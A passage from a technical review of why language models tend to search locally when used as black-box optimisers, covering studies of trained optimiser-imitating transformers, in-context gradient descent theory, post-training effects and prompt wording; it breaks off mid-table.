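The learning rate can lie anywhere from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ on a logarithmic scale. The position of the first value on that scale is

$$\frac{\log_{10}(0.0021238)+6}{4}\approx 0.8318,$$

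and multiplying by 1,000 and dropping the fraction gives 831. The training method becomes its place in the list of options. Accuracies run from the worst in the record to the best, which is why two similar accuracies become 0 and 999. Two further symbols mark the end of the settings and the end of the trial.

The model learns to predict these tokens from left to right. With $m$ for the header and $h_1,h_2,\dots$ for the tokens of the trials, training pushes up

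$$\sum_i w_i\log P_\theta(h_i\mid m,h_1,\dots,h_{i-1}),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 0 for the separating symbols and 1 for everything else. This is the next-token objective with the punctuation left out. It contains no reward for a search that ends well.

A program gives the trained model the header and the trials so far. The model generates the tokens for the next settings. The program then converts those tokens back into numbers, evaluates the settings and adds the true result to the record.

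### One set of weights, several optimisers

Chen and colleagues ran seven optimisers on two public benchmarks and collected 10 million records from each benchmark. The seven were grid search, grid search in shuffled order, random search, hill climbing, regularised evolution, Eagle Strategy, and the Bayesian optimiser in Vizier, Google's tuning service. Each record's header named the optimiser used. They trained a single model with 250 million weights on these records and on about 750,000 real tuning studies at Google.

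The model changed its search when the researchers changed the optimiser named in the header. When the header named hill climbing, the model's proposals had almost the same distribution as those of real hill climbing, and when it named regularised evolution, they matched that method. After 100 trials, the best values the model had found were close to those of the original optimisers in average and spread. The main exception was Vizier's optimiser, the most complicated of the seven, where the model did slightly worse than the original on one type of function.

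The weights and the objective were the same in every case, so they can't explain why the model searched locally under one name and broadly under another.

In *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) came closer to the way developers train language models. They used the standard next-token objective and small versions of the Qwen3 design, with 2 million to 80 million weights. Their dataset, BBO-Pile, has 557,100 records from six optimisers, which each ran 30 times on each of 3,095 problems, with 100 trials per run. One optimiser is random search, one is evolutionary, and the other four use statistical models of the function being optimised.

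Here too, changing the name in the header was enough to switch methods. The largest model's results were often close to those of the original optimisers, even on some sets of settings absent from its training data. But two methods can find equally good values in different places, so Klein and colleagues also tested whether the model searched like an optimiser. They gave both the same 40 past trials and drew 500 proposals from each. In the plotted cases, the two sets of proposals became more similarly distributed as training went on.

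The copies were less accurate on mathematical test functions with search spaces that the model had not seen, and these functions are the problems most like those Redko and colleagues used. Klein and colleagues think this is partly because the surfaces of these functions vary more. The model had also seen few such functions, since more than 90% of Klein and colleagues' problems come from two collections of machine-learning tasks.

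These results suggest a reason the one-line instruction to use Bayesian optimisation made no visible difference in the black-box probe. Naming a method changes OptFormer's search because, in its training data, that name preceded a very large number of searches by that method. A language model's training data probably rarely contains the name "Bayesian optimisation" followed by the points the method tried.

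### Learning histories against expert play

An experiment by Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, isolates the data more cleanly, because it includes a control with the same objective and different records. They let a reinforcement learning algorithm learn many tasks from scratch, saved everything it did along the way, and trained a model to predict each next action from the history before it:

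$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is what the player sees at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history. The control, expert distillation, used the same method but trained only on play by experts that had already mastered each task.

In the simplest test, a player had 100 pulls on a bandit with ten arms. The records came from the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, which gives each arm a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more often, so it returns to neglected arms. In 95% of the training tasks the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms, and in testing they favoured even-numbered arms just as strongly. The model trained on learning histories still did nearly as well as UCB, so it had not simply memorised where the rewards usually were. The model trained on expert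 play did badly whether the rewards favoured odd or even arms, though it beat random guessing when they favoured odd ones, as in most of its training.

The same thing happened in small grid worlds where the player had to find an invisible goal by trial and error. Models trained on learning histories explored, found the goal and went back to it, whereas models trained on expert play mostly failed to explore. When Laskin and colleagues started both kinds of model with a history of mediocre play, the models trained on learning histories improved until they were close to optimal, while those trained on expert play stayed at roughly the level of that history.

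An expert that already knows the goal's location goes straight to it, so its records contain no searching for a model to copy. People who publish work on optimisation also often write up the solution and leave out the failed attempts. A language model could therefore explore too little because it has seen too few examples of exploration. However, the models trained by expert distillation failed to improve, which is different from improving in small steps near the best point.

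Laskin and colleagues also varied how much history the model could see. In one grid world, the model needed two to four complete attempts in its context to learn a nearly optimal strategy. Training text that shows only a fragment of a search would presumably teach a model little about how to search, even if the fragment came from an optimiser that explores.

### Exploring by predicting the best action

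Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the best action and found that it explores, although such training might be expected to make it greedy.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a set of past actions and rewards from a task and predicts the best action for that task. The researchers generated the tasks themselves, so they knew the best action in each. The main bandit experiment had five arms, with average payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and noisy rewards. The training histories were a haphazard mixture of pulls. In testing, the model started with no history and chose one arm at a time, receiving the reward after each pull. Over 500 pulls it did as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, two classical methods designed to explore.

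A simplified case shows why. Suppose arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays 0.9 in 30% of the training tasks and 0.3 in the rest, and one pull is enough to find out which. B's average is

$$0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.3=0.48,$$

so a player who cares only about the next pull always chooses A. A model trained to name the best arm gives B a probability of 30%, because B is the right answer in 30% of tasks. If a program samples from these probabilities, there is a 97% chance that it will try B within the first ten pulls. From then on, the model knows which arm is better and sticks to it.

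This is posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling when applied to bandits, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Lee and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of their model behaves exactly like posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution perfectly and the actions in the training histories depended only on what was visible at the time. The exploration also depends on sampling from the model, because with greedy decoding the model in the example would choose A every time.

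The training data affected the model's behaviour here too. Lee and colleagues trained another model on histories with extra pulls of the best arm, as if an expert had supplied some of them. When tested on fixed sets of past results, this model was more cautious than the original and preferred arms whose good results were based on plenty of data. The original still behaved like Thompson sampling.

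This is hard to apply to language models mainly because their training labels may be poor. In a web page that records a search, the next token is whatever the author tried, which may not have been a good idea. Lee and colleagues could use the actions of a trained reinforcement learning agent instead of perfect labels with little loss of performance, but that agent had already learned the task.

### Copying how a search spreads

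Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Evolution Transformer*, trained a much smaller network, with about 300,000 weights, to copy evolution strategies, the family of optimisers that includes CMA-ES. The network predicts how the optimiser it copies will change the centre and width of the sampling distribution, rather than predicting tokens. A program draws the candidates.

The four teacher algorithms were hill climbing, a simplified CMA-ES, and two other evolution strategies, SNES and OpenAI-ES. In separate training runs, the network learned to copy each of them from searches on a handful of five-dimensional test functions. On a function that slopes steadily in one direction, the copy of SNES widened its search distribution as it went so that it could take bigger steps, unlike a search confined to small moves around its best point.

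The training loss makes this more interesting. For a copy and a teacher with widths $\sigma$ and $\sigma_T$ and the same centre, it equals, in one dimension,

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_T^2}-\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_T^2}-1\right).$$

A copy half as wide as its teacher has a loss of 0.32, and one twice as wide has a loss of 0.81, so this objective penalises searching too widely more than searching too narrowly. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch in the other direction and would swap the two losses. The network learned to widen its search despite this mild bias towards narrowness, though the bias may have had little effect because each network had only one teacher to match.

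Evolution Transformer's designers built in much of the optimiser, so it is weaker evidence about language models than OptFormer. The program supplies the random draws, and the network's inputs include slopes already estimated from differences in value. Lange and colleagues therefore did not test whether a network can work out a slope from only a list of points and results.

### Retraining a large language model

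*SemanticOpt* (2026) comes closest to this test with a full-sized language model. Meindl, Tian and colleagues further trained Qwen 3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, on more than 100,000 searches by HEBO, a Bayesian optimiser. Each search was written as a conversation in which the model proposed settings and received the result. The model also learned to write down the value it expected and how uncertain it was. An earlier paper, *ZeroShotOpt* (2025), had trained transformers to imitate Bayesian optimisation on artificial functions.

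Meindl and colleagues then compared the model with its original version, using the same prompts. They scored each run on a scale where 1 is the best possible value and 0 is the median result of random sampling. These are averages after 25 evaluations, for six of the nine benchmarks and overall:

| Benchmark | Original Qwen | After training on searches | HEBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil design | 0.462 | 0.797 | 0.738 |
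| Simulated process plant | 0.665 | 0.866 | 0.934 |
| Simulated robot control | 0.846 | 0.982 | 0.933 |
| Paint mixing | 0.897 | 0.971 | 0.871 |
| Neural network design | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.803 |
| Chemical reactions | 0.974 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.872 |

(HEBO comes in several versions, and the column shows the one with a Gaussian process.)

On the benchmarks that Meindl and colleagues plot, the original model usually started well and then stopped improving, while the retrained one kept improving. Retraining worsened results on two benchmarks in the table. Both have only categorical settings, which were rare in the new training data.

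Qwen had presumably read as much about gradient descent as any other language model, yet training it on a comparatively small set of searches that explored still made it a better optimiser. This suggests that its original way of searching was a habit that different text could change. But the scores measure the quality of the final values, which can improve without more exploration. A program also helped the retrained model by taking two of its proposals at each step and keeping the one with the higher expected improvement, a standard formula from Bayesian optimisation that favours uncertainty.

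### What survives of the argument from the objective

Training a model to predict the next token or action does not force it to search greedily. OptFormer and the BBO-Pile models show this most directly, because they learned from raw records with an objective almost identical to a language model's and reproduced methods that explore. If their records had contained only hill climbing, they would have reproduced only hill climbing.

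The results do not establish that text makes ordinary language models greedy. Most of these models are tiny, and they were trained only on searches, written in one format and usually labelled with the name of the method. Ordinary training data seldom contains complete searches. None of these models outputs a verbal explanation of its choices, so the results do not show why language models write "gradient".

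These studies also vary the data much more than the objective. Debnath (2026), in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, did change the objective, by training an optimiser to predict an internal representation of the next point in a search. The paper compares this optimiser with 12 others, including one based on a language model, but they differ from it in many ways besides the objective. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training the same network on the same records with each objective.

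### A history with several possible authors

The objective could still matter when the records have no labels, because the model then has to guess what kind of searcher produced the history. Its prediction is an average over the possible authors $a$, weighted by how probable each one is given the history $h$:

$$P(x\mid h)=\sum_a P(a\mid h)\,P_a(x\mid h).$$

Suppose the permitted region consists of 100 cells. A local author always picks one of the ten cells around the best point so far, and a broad author picks any of the 100, all with equal probability. In the training data, 80% of the authors are broad. After one trial the model can't tell them apart, so it gives each nearby cell a probability of

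$$0.2\times\tfrac{1}{10}+0.8\times\tfrac{1}{100}=2.8\%$$

and each distant cell 0.8%. The nearby cells together have only 28%, but each one is more probable than any distant cell.

With greedy decoding, the model therefore picks a nearby cell. That choice goes into the history, where it counts as evidence about the author. The probability that the author searches locally rises from 20% to 71%, and to 96% after another nearby trial. Every run turns into a local search, although 80% of the authors searched broadly. With ordinary sampling, each run would settle into one kind of search in the same way, but 80% of the runs would be broad.

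The next-token objective is one of three causes of the greedy outcome in the example. It weights authors by how common they are and how well they fit the history, regardless of how well they search. The outcome also requires local authors in the data and a decoding setting that favours the most probable cell.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a theoretical paper on this kind of training, concludes that the strategy a model learns generally depends on which algorithm produced the histories. The exception is when the model learns from optimal actions, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. Web text is much closer to the general case.

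Evidence from mixed, unlabelled records is scarce. Google's 750,000 tuning studies came from several kinds of optimiser, and the data did not reliably identify which one produced each study, so Chen and colleagues treated them all as the work of one randomly mixed algorithm. A version of OptFormer trained only on these studies did about as well on a public benchmark as the best competing method that also learned from earlier tuning tasks. But in that test, a program drew 100 proposals from the model at every step and chose among them by expected improvement. The model's proposals were therefore useful, but the test does not show how widely the model would have searched without the program.

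The probe with ten random points does not fit the simplest version of the several-authors account. A local author would almost never have produced those points, yet the language models went to the best one. They might have been imitating authors who start with scattered points and then refine the best one, which is a common way to run a search. Even the HEBO searches in the *SemanticOpt* training data start with five points that HEBO did not choose.

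Some records also leave out information the author used to produce them. In a textbook demonstration of gradient descent, the author calculates the slope for each step from the function's formula, but a reader who sees only the points and their values would have to estimate it. A model could predict most of these steps by continuing the trend, so it might never learn to estimate the slope.

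## Whether gradient descent inside the network is the cause

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. One theory is that the network does this by performing something like gradient descent in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If so, a model that writes about gradients might be describing something that happens inside it. The theory also seems to support the next-token objective as the explanation, because some networks developed inner gradient steps through training on prediction alone.

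### One attention layer as one gradient step

The best-known version of the theory is in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). Its prompts contain pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y$, followed by a new input whose output the network has to predict. For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, the rule is $y=2x$ and the answer is 6.

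An ordinary program could find the rule by fitting a predictor $\hat y=Wx$ to the $N$ examples. It would use gradient descent to reduce the squared error

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)^2,$$

and one step of size $\eta$ would change the weight by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,x_i.$$

With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the weight changes by $\frac{0.1}{2}(2\times 1+4\times 2)=0.5$. The predictor then gives 1.5 for an input of 3, which is still far from 6.

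An attention layer can produce the same 1.5 without storing $W$ anywhere. Attention compares the current token with each of the others and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. Here the match is the product of the new input and an earlier input, and the information is the earlier output, scaled by $\eta/N$:

$$\frac{0.1}{2}\big(2\times(1\times 3)+4\times(2\times 3)\big)=1.5.$$

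This is the same sum in a different order. The equivalence holds for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns the matches into positive weights adding up to 1. A second layer can take a second step, which brings the weight to 0.875 and the prediction to 2.625. The layer's weights set the step size, so training can tune it. In this example, a step size of 0.4 would reach the correct weight of 2 in one step.

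The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, most of them with ten input variables and ten examples. The trained layer reached the same loss as one well-tuned gradient step. The researchers could also average its weights with the constructed ones, after a simple rescaling, without increasing the loss. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer's errors grew like those of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a layer of this kind minimises its training loss on artificial regression problems by implementing a single gradient step. This result depends partly on how the inputs are distributed.

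Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for uneven curvature. With ordinary softmax attention, the match to gradient descent was looser. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Training on the next item in a sequence

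Those networks had to predict only the output for the last input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict every next item in a sequence, which is closer to a language model's objective. The items were lists of numbers, and the loss was the squared error. Each sequence had a new random rule that produced each item from earlier ones, so the network could not succeed by memorising rules.

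If each item is a single number, such a sequence might start 1, 2, 4. It contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the same examples as before, and a network that fits a weight of 2 to them will predict 8. The network first has to pair each item with the one before it, which the first layer of the trained networks did.

When the researchers supplied ready-made pairs, one-layer networks carried out one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks, including standard ones with softmax, seemed to rescale the problem over several layers so that a gradient step would land close to the best-fitting answer. As sequences got longer, the deeper networks' errors fell in almost the same way as those of an algorithm that does this. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to match the networks.

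So training on next-item prediction can produce gradient-based learning that nobody programmed, which supports the idea that the objective can create an optimiser inside a network. But the training sequences came from rules that a network can learn by fitting a linear predictor, so gradient-based learning was a good way to reduce the loss. As with OptFormer, the training sequences determined which method the network learned.

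### The dispute over pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the theory to language models trained on ordinary text. They also left out the softmax, and showed that the examples in a prompt then have the same effect on an attention layer as adding a matrix to its weights:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i (W_V x_i')\,(W_K x_i')^{\top}.$$

Here $x_i'$ is the network's internal representation of a token in the examples, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ are matrices in the attention layer. A gradient update for a linear layer is also a sum of products like these, but one factor in each product measures the error on an example. In attention, the corresponding factor is the output of $W_V$. Dai and colleagues call these outputs "meta-gradients" by analogy, but the algebra does not show that they reduce any particular loss.

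Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights on six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples for one pass. They looked at questions that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. With the examples in the prompt instead, the smaller model got 85.56% of these right, and the larger one 89.39%.

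This overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because examples in the prompt helped much more than fine-tuning did. On one sentiment task, where the overlap was 91.84%, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The examples must therefore have corrected at least 75% of the model's earlier mistakes, so they would have corrected many of the same ones as fine-tuning even if the two worked in unrelated ways.

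Dai and colleagues also compared the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to the outputs of the attention layers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measurement. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to the same length before subtracting, which leaves part of the original output in both changes. Suppose the original output is $z$, and the two procedures add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each with three times the squared length of $z$. If all three vectors are perpendicular, the similarity comes out as

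$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14.$$

Two unrelated changes can therefore score higher than the language models did.

Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling and added an untrained network as a control. An untrained network cannot learn from examples in its prompt, yet its average similarity over five tasks was 0.088, against 0.086 for the trained model. A positive score on the main measure is therefore poor evidence of inner gradient descent. Some evidence remains, because the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on a corrected comparison of attention patterns, with 0.22 against 0.15.

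Information also flows differently in prompting and fine-tuning. When a network processes a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers below it, but in fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on the layers above it. A version of gradient descent in which each update depends only on lower layers raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 over six tasks, which is still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that most of the supporting studies train networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. They also argue that gradient descent on an average loss gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while a language model's answers can change when the examples are rearranged. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter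 if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. But Shen and colleagues found that the answers of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, depended on order much more than those of two order-sensitive versions of gradient descent.

In the same study, fine-tuning LLaMA on up to eight examples changed its predictions differently than putting those examples in the prompt did. However, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, which does not closely match the few steps that a network could take internally. They also updated only selected parts of the model, because they could not search for every small predictor that might be hidden in it. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

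The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model itself, and the evidence for that comparison is now weak. The networks trained by von Oswald and colleagues apply gradient descent to a small predictor represented in the activations. A language model could still do the latter, and *From Words to Numbers* (2024), a study of using language models to predict numerical outputs, describes the question as still under debate.

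### Methods faster than gradient descent

Even in networks trained on regression, gradient descent may not be the best description. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared transformers with an iterative form of Newton's method, which also uses information about curvature. In the example with pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), it improves an estimate $M$ of $1/S$, where $S=1^2+2^2=5$:

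$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-S M_k^2,\qquad W_k=M_k(1\times 2+2\times 4)=10M_k.$$

Starting it at $M=0.05$ gives the same weight, 0.5, as one gradient step. From there, the two methods approach the correct weight of 2 at very different speeds:

| Further updates | Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.156 | 1.367 |
| 3 | 1.367 | 1.800 |
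| 4 | 1.525 | 1.980 |

Gradient descent needs 15 further updates to get as close as Newton's method does in four.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 input variables and up to 40 examples, then took a prediction from every layer. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer did nearly as well as before. They conclude that the transformer approximates some second-order method, not necessarily Newton's.

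The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues studied also corrected for curvature, and Fu and colleagues mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, show that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts probabilities of categories, though this result again concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights.

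Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network with a limited memory, on the same task. The LSTM behaved more like gradient descent on one example at a time and gave more weight to recent examples. So the method a network learns depends on the type of network as well as on the objective and the data.

*Learning without training* (2025) and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) continued the theoretical work on this question. The first covers the implicit dynamics of in-context learning, and the subtitle of the second suggests that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent". But which of these methods fits the inner predictor matters little for explaining how a model searches for a minimum. Given enough updates, gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same predictor in the regression example, and neither specifies which point to try next.

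### Predicting y and choosing x

The inner process and the search both involve something going downhill, but they change different quantities:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla_W L(W)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\nabla_x f(x).$$

Gradient descent inside the network adjusts a predictor until it fits the values of a fixed set of trials. This differs from a gradient search, which moves to a new trial while the function stays fixed.

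Even if gradient descent inside the network fits a predictor to the past trials perfectly, the model could still choose its next trial in different ways. Suppose it has to minimise an unknown function for $x$ between −5 and 5, the history contains the trials (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the inner process finds $y=2x$. A model that relied fully on this predictor would try $x=-5$, where the predictor is lowest. A model that used it only as a local guide might take a gradient step from the best point, to $1-0.1\times 2=0.8$. A more exploratory model might try a point far from both trials.

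A model can also stay near its best point without an inner predictor, by copying the coordinates that gave the lowest value and changing the last digit.

One good reason to suspect a connection is that the weight of a linear predictor estimates the slope, so a network that fits one has computed most of what a gradient step in $x$ requires. However, the attention layer in the construction computes a prediction for a given input and never outputs the weight. To use the slope, the network would have to extract it, for example by comparing predictions at two inputs, and then subtract a multiple of it from the best point. The regression experiments did not require or test these steps.

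A language model has to predict the next $x$ as well as the values, so an inner process like the one in the sequence experiments could also fit a rule to the past values of $x$ and continue the path. This might contribute to the straight paths in the fifty-trial runs, but it would not explain why the models went to the lowest value in the probe with ten random points.

In-context learning is also too general to explain a preference for local search. If inner gradient descent made transformers search locally, OptFormer and the BBO-Pile models should search locally too, but these transformers reproduce broad searches.

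The word "gradient" is even harder to explain by gradient descent inside the network. According to the theory, a language model also uses inner gradient descent when it labels the sentiment of a sentence from a few examples, but nobody would expect its answer to mention gradients. The small regression networks carry out gradient steps too, and they produce only numbers.

### What would connect the inner process to the search

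We have no evidence that a pretrained language model fits a predictor to a search history and uses it to choose the next point. A method from Fu and colleagues could help to find such evidence. They give a network a fixed set of examples, have it predict the outputs for many new inputs, and fit a weight to its predictions. For example, if a network predicts 1.5 for an input of 3 and 2.0 for an input of 4, the fitted weight is 0.5.

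Researchers could do the same with a history of trials by asking the language model to predict the function's value at many points near the best trial, calculating the slope those predictions imply, and asking the model in a separate run for the next trial. If its proposals consistently moved down the implied slope, that would suggest a connection, particularly if they did so even when the predictions were wrong. The model would have to answer without written reasoning, since it could otherwise calculate the slope there.

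A match would still be only a correlation. To show that the predictor determines the choice, researchers would have to change the slope represented in the activations and find that the next proposal changes too. This would show how the model searches, but not whether it learned to search that way from the next-token objective or from optimisation text.

Separate evidence is needed to show that models use the word "gradient" to report an inner process. If they do, they should use it more often when their proposals depend on an internal slope than when their proposals only stay near the best point, even when the prompts suggest optimisation equally strongly.

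## Later training, the prompt and the usefulness of local search as causes

The next-token objective, the training text and gradient descent inside the network all explain local refinement through pretraining. But the models that Redko and colleagues tested had also gone through post-training, which may have contributed. The wording of the prompt and the fact that local search often works may also have contributed.

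### What the models learned after pretraining

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-120b to reason before answering, and DeepSeek did the same with V3.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro belongs to the same series and also writes out its reasoning, so it almost certainly had similar training. Redko and colleagues did not compare any of the three with a version that had only been pretrained, so their results can't show whether the models searched locally because of pretraining, post-training or both.

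Reinforcement learning could make search more or less greedy, depending on what the training rewards. As in the earlier example with a possible deep valley, rewarding the result of the next trial favours small steps, while rewarding the final result can favour exploring. Much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses maths and programming problems with checkable answers. When a problem ends with a single answer, the model gets no practice in accepting a worse result in one trial to improve a later one.

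Post-training probably also explains why the models wrote out any reasoning, since a model straight from pretraining would often have given only the pair of numbers the prompt asked for. The developers' post-training examples may also mention gradients, so a model could have learned some of its optimisation vocabulary after pretraining.

### Greedy choices after correct reasoning

The most detailed study of greediness in language models, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), uses bandit tasks. Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights each had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of coloured buttons with unknown average payoffs.

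With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth press and kept returning to the best one they had tried.

The smallest model also tended to copy. When the history contained many presses of one button, the model chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues think the copying comes from pretraining, which makes sense because an item that keeps recurring in a text is likely to recur again. But the largest model rarely copied and was still greedy, so copying can't fully explain the greediness.

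Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a value for each button and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87% of cases, but after these correct calculations it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made a greedy choice 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). A greedy choice here means the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried. This can differ from the right button only while some buttons are untried, so the model was returning to a familiar button after identifying an untried one as right.

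Gemma's reasoning named a strategy that explores and contained correct arithmetic, but its final choice followed a different rule. Even a correct calculation in a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence about its final choice than one might expect, at least for a model of this size.

Further training reduced the greediness. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on bandit tasks with reinforcement learning. They credited each press with the rewards that followed it in the same game, so training could reinforce a press that revealed a good button. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about half of the ten buttons, an increase of about 12 percentage points. Its coverage had fallen at 10,000 updates, so a shorter experiment would have suggested the opposite. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised coverage to 70%.

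Imitation also worked. After training on 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm, a model did about as well as UCB, which agrees with the results for OptFormer and related models.

Schmied and colleagues trained existing models further, so their results show that later training can make a model less greedy, but not whether the models' original post-training had made them more greedy.

### Less variety after post-training

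Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, did compare models before and after post-training, on a much simpler task. They switched off each model's thinking mode, asked it to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and read off the probability it gave to each digit, which ideally would be 10%.

| Model | Most probable digit | Least probable digit |
|---|---|---|
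| Qwen3-8B, pretraining only | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after post-training | 66.2% | below 0.01% |
| OLMo3-7B, pretraining only | 13.6% | 5.7% |
| OLMo3-7B, after post-training | 69.4% | 0.02% |

After post-training, two digits shared 97% of the probability in Qwen's case. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), by West and Potts, argues the same point about variety more broadly, as its title indicates. (Base models have had only pretraining, and aligned models have had further training to behave as their developers want.)

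This kind of sharpening could turn a mild preference for nearby points into a near certainty. In the earlier example, where the best point was at $x=0.52$, the first decimal had a 37% probability of being 5. If post-training sharpened the model's probabilities as strongly as it did Qwen's, the model would almost always write 5. But sharpening only strengthens a preference that already exists. OLMo's most likely digit was 3, for no obvious reason, so something other than sharpening must make points near the best one the most likely.

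Raising the temperature did not fix the problem in Gu and colleagues' tests, even at values far above the usual range. Showing the model its earlier picks helped much more. With the full list in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to uniform sampling and tended to jump away from its recent picks. The black-box prompt also lists earlier attempts, yet the models in those experiments stayed near one of them. Since at least some models can use a history to spread out their picks when the task requires it, an inability to behave randomly does not explain narrow search very well.

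Gu and colleagues suggest that this inability may also be one reason models fail to act on what they know. That could be true for strategies that require random choices, but it does not explain Gemma's behaviour with UCB, which needs no randomness because it always picks the button with the highest value.

### What the prompt asks for

In their prompt, Redko and colleagues gave the best loss so far, asked for lower values and ruled out repeats. The quickest way to comply is to take the best point in the history and change a digit or two. They gave no hint that a bad result might still be useful for what it revealed. The extra line about Bayesian optimisation changed none of these instructions, which may be another reason it made no visible difference.

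Earlier work suggests that details of the prompt can matter a lot. *Exploring the True Potential* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on black-box problems and, according to *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026), found that they swung between almost uniform sampling and greedy collapse when the order of the prompt changed. Schmied and colleagues cite *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), which found that models do not explore reliably in bandit tasks. In Schmied and colleagues' own tests, the most effective remedy was to have every button tried once at the start. With those results in its history, the largest Gemma model came close to UCB. It could evidently choose well among buttons that had been tried, but was weak at trying new ones.

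Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher (2024) posed one problem in two ways in *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language*. The task was to set five magnets in a simulated accelerator so that an electron beam reached a target position and size. One prompt explained the magnets and gave the beam's measurements. The other asked the model to minimise a function of five variables, without mentioning an accelerator. The function's value was the sum of the four errors in the beam's position and size.

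They tested 14 models, with nine runs of up to 50 steps for each prompt. These are the average final errors for six of them, in micrometres:

| Model | Accelerator explained | Function to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11,593 | 1,197 |
| GPT-4 | 1,849 | 1,213 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2,184 | 962 |
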